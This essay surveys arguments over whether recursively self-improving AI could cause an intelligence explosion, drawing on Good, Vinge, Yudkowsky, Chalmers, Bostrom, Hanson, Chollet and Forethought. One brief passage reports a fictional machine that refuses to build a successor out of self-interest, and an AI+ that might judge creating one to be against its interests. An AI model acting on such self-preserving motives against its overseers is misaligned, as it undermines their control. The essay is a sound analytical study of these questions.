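# Can Self-Improving AI Reach the Singularity, and Can People Foresee What It Would Mean?

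## What the Singularity and self-improving AI mean

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical transition in which technology advances so fast, or minds become so capable, that ordinary expectations about the future fail. In the most discussed version, artificial intelligence (AI) causes it through recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next ones. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by RSI. Its expected product is superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual field.

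The idea of the singularity is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it interested mainly a few mathematicians, futurists and science-fiction writers. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were using the word to describe the present. In July of that year Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declared that the singularity had arrived, and described it as one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Many people who use the word in a different sense would say that a smooth curve with no tipping point isn't a singularity. These senses need to be separated before anyone can argue about whether the singularity will happen.

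### Three meanings of one word

The standard classification of views about the Singularity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a fairly modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil is the best-known advocate of accelerating change. The core claim is that technology helps create more technology, so change speeds up, and people tend to underestimate it because they expect the coming decades to bring only as much change as past ones did. The strong claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so a careful forecaster can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

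To Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, the singularity meant that people could no longer foresee the future. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules." Yudkowsky calls this school the Event Horizon. Its strong claim is that a future run by smarter minds is wholly unpredictable to people. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played chess as well as it does. On Vinge's account, self-improving software is only one way to create superhuman intelligence. Computer networks might "wake up", people might merge closely enough with their machines to count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to raise human intelligence directly.

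The third meaning is the intelligence explosion, a phrase the statistician I. J. Good coined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities could design better machines than people can. In Yudkowsky's strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it runs into physical limits.

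The core claims fit together fairly well. Accelerating technology eventually produces tools that raise intelligence, those tools speed up the making of better tools, and the world becomes stranger than most people expect. But the strong claims conflict with each other. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, well after smarter-than-human AI arrives. According to the Event Horizon school, that forecast is worthless because it tries to predict what a superhuman mind will do. According to the intelligence explosion school, it is much too slow because research would by then run at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Those two schools also disagree about prediction itself, since anyone who says the explosion will end in superintelligence is predicting what lies past the horizon.

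Evidence for one meaning of the Singularity does not carry over to another. A steady exponential trend in chip prices supports Kurzweil's meaning but does little to support Good's. A proof that nobody can foresee a superintelligence's moves would support Vinge's, but would leave open whether an AI can make itself superintelligent. Yudkowsky was a partisan of the third school when he drew up this classification, and the thinkers in it do not fit neatly into separate schools. In his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Good's argument in full, approves of it, and expects superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales.

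### How the terms changed hands

Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining "Singularity" in this sense. Vinge himself cites an earlier use of the word. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann in the 1950s about accelerating technology and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the Singularity, because without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

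The young Yudkowsky took the word from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 mailing-list message, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and finding a sentence in it about "a place where extrapolation breaks down". Within months of reading it, he wrote *Staring Into The Singularity*. He announced the essay in November 1996 as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, which is purely an Event Horizon idea.

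Five years later, the emphasis had moved to how AI would improve itself. The glossary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defines a "seed AI" as "An AI designed for self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement." Such a program would read and understand its own design, find a better one, and adopt it. On an undated page, Yudkowsky advises readers to forget the word "Singularity" because it had collected too many other associations, and describes Good's intelligence explosion as what happens when a sufficiently smart AI can rewrite itself. Good's own argument has machines designing *other* machines, so it would hold even if no machine ever rewrote its own code.

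### What "its own programming" is

The idea of a seed AI came before today's systems and fits them awkwardly. Nobody wrote the core of a large language model line by line. A program (the training code) ran over an enormous collection of text and other material (the training data) and adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicted that material well. The weights contain what the model has learned. Engineers put a scaffold around the finished model, an ordinary program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. All of this runs on chips. An AI that "improves its own programming" might be changing any of these parts, and which one it changes matters a good deal.

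The scaffold is the easiest part for an AI to change, because it is ordinary source code of the kind that models already write. An AI can give itself a better search tool or a better way to check its work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) classifies existing self-improving systems by what they alter: the prompt, a store of memories and skills, the weights, or the scaffold code. It ranks the scaffold as the most fundamental. That ranking is open to question, since a system can rewrite its entire scaffold without changing the model inside. Fewer systems change the weights. One of them, GENOME, applies evolutionary methods to small sets of added weights and keeps the variants that perform better.

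Better training code makes the next model cheaper or stronger but leaves the existing one unchanged. Much of the gain is in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs less computing power to reach a given level of capability. AI can also improve through its training data. The clearest case is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games, while its code stayed fixed. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare this to cultural evolution in humans, who became vastly more capable through books and tools with hardly any change in their genes. In this analogy, changes to code and chip designs correspond to genetic evolution. Genewein and colleagues add that such changes may matter far more for AI than genetic change has for people, because AI systems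 can access their own blueprints quickly and in fine detail.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a software loop, a chip-technology loop and a chip-production loop. The loops differ in generation time, which is how long one full round takes. The software loop has the shortest because a round takes only as long as training a new model, while chip production has the longest because it requires building new factories. Many disagreements about how fast an intelligence explosion could go are disagreements about generation time.

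In practice, an AI builds a successor more often than it edits itself. Today's models normally have their weights frozen after training, so a better training method improves the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that this has not happened yet. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Axios quotes the company's co-founder Jack Clark on a future in which each version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, builds the next without human involvement. Self-improvement in this sense happens across successive models, which is much closer to Good's machines designing machines than to a program revising its own source code. Genewein and colleagues use "self" only to mean that the process refers back to itself, without any philosophical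 implication.

### One round of the loop

Suppose an AI system is working on the training code for the next model. It writes a change to the code, such as a way to do one of the calculations with less computation. Then it trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. If the change helps, the system keeps it. The company trains its next large model with the improved code, and if that model is better at research, it proposes the next change.

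Anthropic runs a small version of this every time it releases a model. As Anthropic describes the test, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The test therefore includes proposing, implementing, testing and keeping changes. It lacks the last step, because the faster code trains a toy model and Claude itself doesn't change. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speedup in real training. Many impressive demonstrations also lack this step, so it is worth checking each time whether the improvement goes back into the system that made it.

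Zhang and colleagues use a three-level scale of self-improvement from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The lowest level is self-modification, as in a computer virus that keeps altering its own code without getting better at anything. Weak recursive self-improvement (RSI) improves performance at a task within a fixed method, and tends to run into diminishing returns. Strong RSI improves the ability to improve. AlphaZero is an example of weak RSI, because each version played better than the last but the learning procedure stayed as its designers had written it. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong RSI. Genewein and colleagues similarly hold that weak loops are arguably running already, for instance where AI helps to write research code or design chips, while full autonomy remains ahead.

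### Four degrees of self-improvement

People who say that AI is "improving itself" may mean any of four things. With AI assistance, humans run the research and AI speeds up parts of it. Under full automation, AI does all of the research, including choosing what to work on. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs are held fixed. Singular growth means that the curve in a mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date.

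None of these guarantees the next, as the example of an imaginary laboratory shows. Without help from AI, its researchers need twelve months to produce a model twice as capable as the last one. They spend six of those months writing code and six on everything else. The laboratory never hires anyone or buys another chip. The table gives the length of each successive round, in months, under four assumptions. All the figures are invented.

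| What happens | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes all the code, people do the rest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| AI does everything, but problems harden faster than it improves | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| AI does everything and improves faster than problems harden, down to a two-month minimum | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| As above, with no minimum | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the top row, AI has doubled the pace of research and cannot raise it further, because six months of human work remain however good AI gets at coding. Yudkowsky made the same point about the chip industry in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If Intel's engineers had far faster desktop computers, chips would perhaps double in power every seventeen months instead of every eighteen, because computer speed is not what limits their work. Anthropic reports a milder case from its own offices, where AI now produces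 code faster than people can review it, making review a new bottleneck.

In the next row, no humans are involved, and progress still slows because the remaining problems get harder faster than the models get better at research. J. Storrs Hall argued in *Self-Improving AI* (2007) that if people can build an AI equal to a human, that AI can presumably build another equal to itself, but this doesn't establish whether either can keep improving without limit.

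In the third row, the rounds get shorter without outside help. Real laboratories get a great deal of outside help, so this condition is easy to overlook. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows roughly tenfold a year. They multiply the gains from better hardware (1.5 times), more spending (2.5 times) and more efficient algorithms (3 times). Progress that speeds up because investors are paying for more chips is real but not self-sustaining. Self-sustaining acceleration does not strictly require full automation, since the definition holds human labour fixed but does not set it at zero. If a constant staff chose directions for increasingly capable AI, the rounds might in principle shorten in the same way.

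Only the bottom row is singular. Its doubling times of four months, two, one, a half and so on never add up to more than eight months, so the model doubles infinitely many times within that period. No physical laboratory could do that. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, friction normally slows growth long before it becomes infinite, producing an S-shaped curve. But an intelligence explosion doesn't require infinite growth. In the third row, where each round takes at least two months, the laboratory completes four rounds in just under a year and ends up with a model sixteen times as capable as the one it started with. Its researchers working alone would have managed a single doubling in that time.

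## The case that self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

In the imaginary laboratory, the rounds got shorter only when the AI improved faster than the remaining problems got harder. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion needs a reason to think the same will happen in real AI research. Good thought this was obvious and wrote only three sentences about it.

### What "unquestionably" assumes

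Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he concludes that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'."

By definition, such a machine is better than people at designing machines, but it doesn't follow that it can design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing step in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that if humans designed the machine, then human designers are capable of producing a machine that intelligent. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it can design one more intelligent than itself.

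Even with this repair, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on several assumptions that people question. The process has to repeat, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes is only implicit in Good's text. The gains must not dwindle. Good also moves from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen, which assumes that someone wants the next machine and has the means to build it. He doesn't say how long each round takes, so his argument would allow an explosion lasting centuries.

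Good did consider whether a machine would be willing to design a better one. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build such a machine, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no argument for that guess, though it covers the whole step from human-level AI to something far beyond it.

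The deduction depends most heavily on its starting point, a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything. Good thought one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. According to Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, such a machine would be enough to start an explosion, but far more than is needed. A machine that was very good at AI research might be enough, even if it was bad at other things.

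In his most famous line, Good wrote that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Chalmers and Yudkowsky both leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers wanted an argument so explicit that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they rejected. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each premise holds only if nothing stops intelligent systems from using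 their capacity to create other intelligent systems, a condition he calls "absent defeaters".

Chalmers bases his case that AI will arrive on the existence of human intelligence. He argues that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to produce it much faster. Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether the resulting system would be conscious.

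Chalmers's argument for the step to AI+ depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction makes human-level minds, but doing it better doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain isn't a more intelligent one. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or let the learning run for longer. A sceptic could reply that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, or that humans can't create minds more intelligent than their own. Chalmers can't rule these out, but it would be quite a coincidence if evolution had recently reached the limit of possible intelligence.

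Getting from AI+ to AI++ is harder. The first machine smarter than its creator, AI₁, is smarter by some amount δ. Suppose that any machine smarter than its creator by at least δ can build a successor smarter than itself by at least δ. Then AI₁ can build AI₂, AI₂ can build AI₃, and by induction the sequence continues, with each machine smarter than the last by at least δ. The supposition rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

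Without this thesis, the machines could go on improving forever without ever becoming much more intelligent. If each is 10% smarter than the last, the forty-ninth successor is over a hundred times as intelligent as the machine that began the series. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no successor ever gets more than about 21% above the start. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed out that his definitions require every step to be at least δ. This answers the logical objection but leaves open whether machines would keep taking steps of that size.

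Chalmers's main evidence that the gains would continue is that small differences in design ability seem to make a large difference to what people design. He notes that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. One example is weak evidence, and Turing also had an unusual education. If people below some threshold can't design computers at all, crossing that threshold once is also poor evidence that the gains continue above it. Chalmers's fallback argument is that even if intelligence soon levels off, machines could still get faster and more numerous, and a system that did five years of the Manhattan Project's work in one second would be close enough to superintelligence for most purposes.

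Chalmers also has to answer people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, takes the growing quantity to be the general intelligence of artificial agents. Chalmers's argument needs only some capacity, such as programming ability, where an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. Other abilities then grow explosively only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, or with the ability to build systems that have them. He finds this more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

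Chalmers limits what counts as a defeater, because if the word covered anything that might prevent a singularity, his conclusion would be only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motives. People might decide not to build AI+, governments might forbid it, or an AI+ might see that creating a successor is against its own interests. He considers motives the most likely obstacle. When he raised the possibility of a government ban at the West Point military academy, his audience agreed that the United States wouldn't impose one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to reach AI+ first.

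A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks challenged the argument with a parallel one about teaching. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including teaching teachers. Such a person could teach even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". This reasoning has the same form as Good's, yet nobody expects a teaching explosion, so anyone who believes in the intelligence explosion has to explain how designing AI differs from teaching. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain would bring diminishing returns in teaching, and that AI design may have no such limit.

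### Closing the loop

Yudkowsky argues that throughout human progress so far, each generation has passed its knowledge on to the same kind of brain. This is why he expects self-improving AI to break with the past. He developed the argument in 2008, in essays during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI's sudden leap in capability.

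One of those essays, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes progress as a stack of layers. Evolution built the brain. The brain developed ways of gaining knowledge, such as science, which produced knowledge that people use to solve practical problems. People have improved the upper layers enormously but not the brain itself, so a physicist's brain today works much as a hunter-gatherer's did. Yudkowsky later made the same point in economic terms. Farming, science and computers all produced returns, but nobody could reinvest them in a bigger brain, faster neurons or better neural algorithms, whereas a seed AI could reinvest its gains in all three.

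If intelligence rises in direct proportion to the total effort that has gone into designing it, then a constant effort, such as steady natural selection, raises it in a straight line. But if the mind's own intelligence supplies the effort, a smarter mind puts in more effort each year, and intelligence grows exponentially even though the problem is no easier than before. This is a good reason not to extend old trends past the point where AI starts improving itself, but we can't infer from it how steep the new curve would be.

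To show how much the speed of growth depends on the time between generations, Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It went that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, from the decay of other particles. If the neutrons released immediately had reached 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, because each generation would have been far shorter. Yudkowsky uses the reactor as an analogy and doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI that rewrites its own software or rents more computers can reinvest its gains sooner than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

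He concludes that a self-improving mind without outside help will either get stuck or improve explosively, with only a narrow range of minds in between. AI has since contributed to AI research gradually, over several years, but this is only weak evidence against his conclusion because people and new chips have been helping all along.

The argument assumes that each improvement makes possible more than one further improvement of the same size. Hanson instead expected growth to be spread across a whole economy of AIs. Yudkowsky doubts that returns drop just above the human level, because he sees plenty of room for improvement there. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and they do science with brains that evolved mainly for outwitting other humans. He knows of no reason why building minds should suddenly become much harder just beyond that point.

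### Evidence from human evolution

Human ancestry is the best-documented case of minds improving over a long period. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, evolution should have slowed drastically. By Yudkowsky's figures, evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. He admits that these markers are arbitrary and the comparison is "incredibly oversimplified".

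His argument from brain size is better. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same work with slightly less. If extra thinking were worth little, or extra neurons added little thinking, natural selection would then favor saving the energy, and the brain would shrink. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so more efficient brains must have made further brain tissue more worth having. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

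In population genetics, a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has roughly a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. A mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance, and in a population of half a million it needs about 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller advantages usually disappear. Since evolution kept improving the brain, the advantage from each improvement can't have become tiny.

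This evidence counts against the view that steady gains in intelligence always demand exponentially more brain tissue or more selection, but it doesn't show how large the returns to a self-improving AI would be. Competition between early humans probably strengthened selection for better brains over time, so steady progress may partly reflect that growing pressure. Mates may also have favoured small differences in cleverness more than their usefulness justified. And the record reflects reproductive success, which is very different from skill at designing minds.

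Chalmers's appeal to evolution also faces a selection effect. Intelligent life may need extraordinary luck to evolve, but only planets where it did evolve have anyone to study the question. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised this objection, and Chalmers responded by giving his evolutionary argument a secondary role.

Perhaps the most serious doubt is that humans pulled so far ahead of other species because of language, which let them accumulate knowledge, and a species can cross that threshold only once. Yudkowsky answers that humans may have barely crossed it, since they can't copy a skill from one head to another as AIs could. But he concedes that crossing it at all might have brought most of the benefit. His argument that engineers should find improving intelligence easier than evolution did is stronger. Evolution almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half-finished versions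 are useless, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it.

### Effort against resistance

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Bostrom reduced the dispute to a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement, so when it is high, a lot of effort produces a small gain.

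At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, and that effort grows as the system becomes more capable. What happens next depends on recalcitrance, his term for how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate. If it rises faster than that, growth slows.

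An explosion therefore requires recalcitrance to stay low enough for long enough. It may rise instead, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Bostrom replies that some large gains may be available to a human-level system as soon as it arrives. If the world already has far more chips than the system needs, it can expand onto them at once, and if it can read well, it can absorb much of what humans have written. These are good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but the spare chips and unread text will run out. A longer explosion needs recalcitrance to stay low after that, and the equation doesn't show whether it will. Genewein and colleagues likewise consider it unknown when such frictions would start to slow the automation of AI research.

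### Which loop could run fastest

Recalcitrance may differ between the inputs to AI. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill estimate separately how each of the three loops in their Forethought paper would behave once AI had taken over the work. The last column of the table shows how much effective computing power could grow before reaching physical limits.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it could keep accelerating by itself | Room for growth |
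|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | About 50% | 10 trillion times |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | About 65% | A further million times |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 100,000 times |

Some software improvements avoid even the three-month delay, because engineers can fine-tune an existing model in far less time than it takes to train a new one. The software loop will probably also be the first that AI fully automates, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record how their own staff do it. Chip design relies more on experiments with physical materials and on specialist knowledge passed from master to apprentice. Chip production needs capable robots, and AI has advanced relatively slowly in robotics.

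The software loop is also the one Forethought thinks least likely to keep accelerating. A loop accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. The case for chip production is fairly simple, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and better designs raise output further. Software has no such guarantee, and Forethought puts its chance of accelerating at no better than even. All these estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the reasoning behind them in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, but warn that it is a rough note in which they have less confidence.

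If the recent relationship between effective computing power and capability holds, a ten-trillion-fold gain from software would produce about four jumps in capability as large as the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. That is less dramatic than the multiplier sounds, but it would still be an extraordinary change if it happened within a year or two.

A software explosion could begin with a growing number of AI researchers, even if they don't design smarter machines. Ord observes that recent models of the process often track efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do with a given number of chips. If AI researchers reduce the computing power each of them needs, more copies can work at once and find further efficiency gains. Ord calls this a labour explosion and treats it as a lower bound, since the same researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. This version avoids the hardest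 part of Chalmers's proportionality thesis because it doesn't require the machines to become better designers. It still requires new efficiency gains to appear as fast as the extra researchers use up the easy ones.

If the software loop stalls, progress could still accelerate through improvements in chip technology and chip production. Forethought puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% when chip production is included. Better chips would also make new software improvements possible, which could restart the software loop. But an explosion that had to wait for chip production would be much less sudden than the one Yudkowsky describes, in which an AI goes from human-level research to superintelligence on existing computers.

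## The case that self-improvement slows down

Many sceptics expect delays long before progress has to wait for new chip factories, but they object to different claims. Some deny that self-improving AI would cause an explosion. Others accept very fast growth but expect it to take years, or to occur across a whole economy rather than in one machine. Still others accept rapid progress in AI but doubt that society would change as quickly.

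### One machine against an economy

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors considering a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and use each generation of tools to build the next, until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince anyone that this plan would work, and why a self-improving AI should be easier to believe in than self-improving toolmakers.

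Hanson had in mind the real case of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build this kind of toolset. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone what computers would be good for, yet his team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that a useful tool takes a few key insights plus thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

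Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making it 50% better raises that performance by only 2.5%, which is probably too little to lead to the next improvement. If it accounts for half, the gain is 25%. Easier copying and pasting didn't improve the part of the brain that thinks of good arguments, whereas an AI could work directly on its own ability to think of them. This answers the Engelbart example fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the improvements should come from one AI project rather than many.

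Hanson argues that whether one AI project could get far ahead of the others depends on whether AI improves mainly through better architecture, meaning its most basic design, or through better content, meaning the many small modules a system accumulates. Companies can share and copy content, so if content matters most, the whole industry may grow very quickly without anyone getting far ahead. To do so, one project would need a long series of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even this "nowhere near enough". He saw AI research as endless variations on a few old ideas. He later argued, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, that progress in academic fields, measured by citations per paper, comes in small steps. According to AI Impacts, examples of single innovations that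 made a system much better could change his mind.

Hanson also sees evidence in history that a head start is worth less than it used to be. The first humans with modern brains replaced nearly everyone else. The first farmers supplied only about 20% to 50% of the later population in the places he looked at, because their neighbours learned to farm too. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and starting the Industrial Revolution multiplied its share of later descendants by less than 2.5. Knowledge now spreads so easily that latecomers can copy the leaders. Hanson repeated the argument in *AI risk again* (2023), noting that individual ventures have always been small compared with the world economy.

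The evidence so far favours Hanson's view that progress comes from many small steps. Genewein and colleagues attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to accumulated small changes, and only a small part to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that forecast has held up less well.

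But Hanson thought the world might move over several years to an economy that doubles every week to every month, so he was not arguing for slow growth. Yudkowsky pointed out that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't outpace each other than that they won't all outpace humans. Hanson answered that the AIs would depend on the same laws and property rights that protect people, which is an argument about whether humans would be safe in such an economy.

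### A brain in a jar

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, denies that an intelligence explosion is possible. He published *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017, and Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Chollet expects a better brain to make little difference by itself, because most of what we call human intelligence is stored outside our heads, in books, computers and institutions. He objects to treating intelligence as a brain in a jar that someone could make smarter without changing anything around it. He thinks a human brain is specialised for being human, and in an octopus's body might not keep the animal alive for more than a few days. He argues that a clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would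 be "but a hairless ape", and that people with extremely high IQs don't achieve proportionally extreme things.

Chollet supports this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies with the example of a coin. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another head at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2), so after a thousand heads in a row, the rule makes another head almost certain. Someone who considers every possible sequence equally likely would still say 50%. The theorem averages over all those sequences, including the ones in which past flips are no guide to future flips. In our world, past events do help predict future ones, so some ways of learning are more general than others. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was annoyed by Chollet's essay, calls the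 theorem trivial.

The comparison with very clever people is also weak. Albert Einstein didn't have a brain a hundred times larger than anyone else's, and humans differ from one another far less than an AI might differ from a human. By Chollet's reasoning, if the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets, people can't either. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, which learned Go from scratch and far surpassed human play in three days. This is weaker evidence against Chollet than it seems, because the rules of Go are so simple that a computer can contain the program's entire environment, and every game ends with a definite winner. Chollet's argument has more force when a system has to learn from the outside world. Yudkowsky replies that such a system would need some experience, but not necessarily a lot.

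Chollet also argues that when you improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he still calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and agrees that you can speed up any kind of problem-solving. Science is his main example of these bottlenecks. It produces the tools and knowledge that make more science possible, yet he thinks physics advanced no further between 1950 and 2000 than in the fifty years before. Researchers need longer training as knowledge grows, and each masters a narrower field.

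Yudkowsky points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks. That refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. It is weaker support for an intelligence explosion, since the economy grows by only a few percent a year. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky largely concedes that recent scientific progress has been linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and wouldn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. He offers no evidence for this, and progress has also become more expensive in industries where companies have strong incentives to be efficient.

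A newer version of the friction argument puts numbers on the delay. Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, models an agent that makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress. Its chance of making progress with a given test is therefore

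β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one hypothesis in ten is worth testing, a brilliant agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and a mediocre one with β = 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the brilliant agent is not quite five times as fast. Even if good hypotheses become extremely rare, its advantage can't exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). Both agents also have to wait for each test to finish. In simulations where physical tests took a hundred times as long as digital ones, an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish with physical tests and 9.4 with digital ones.

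The nine-times limit follows from Luuk's assumption that intelligence only helps you choose what to test. A good scientist can also invent a faster test, or learn more from a failed one. Luuk accepts that the delays matter less in purely digital work, which includes much of AI research. The model therefore gives a reason to expect new medicines and materials to arrive more slowly than a superintelligence could think of them, but much less reason to think the software loop would stall.

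### Fishing in a deep pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that its intelligence will then grow fast enough, for long enough, to exceed people's by orders of magnitude.

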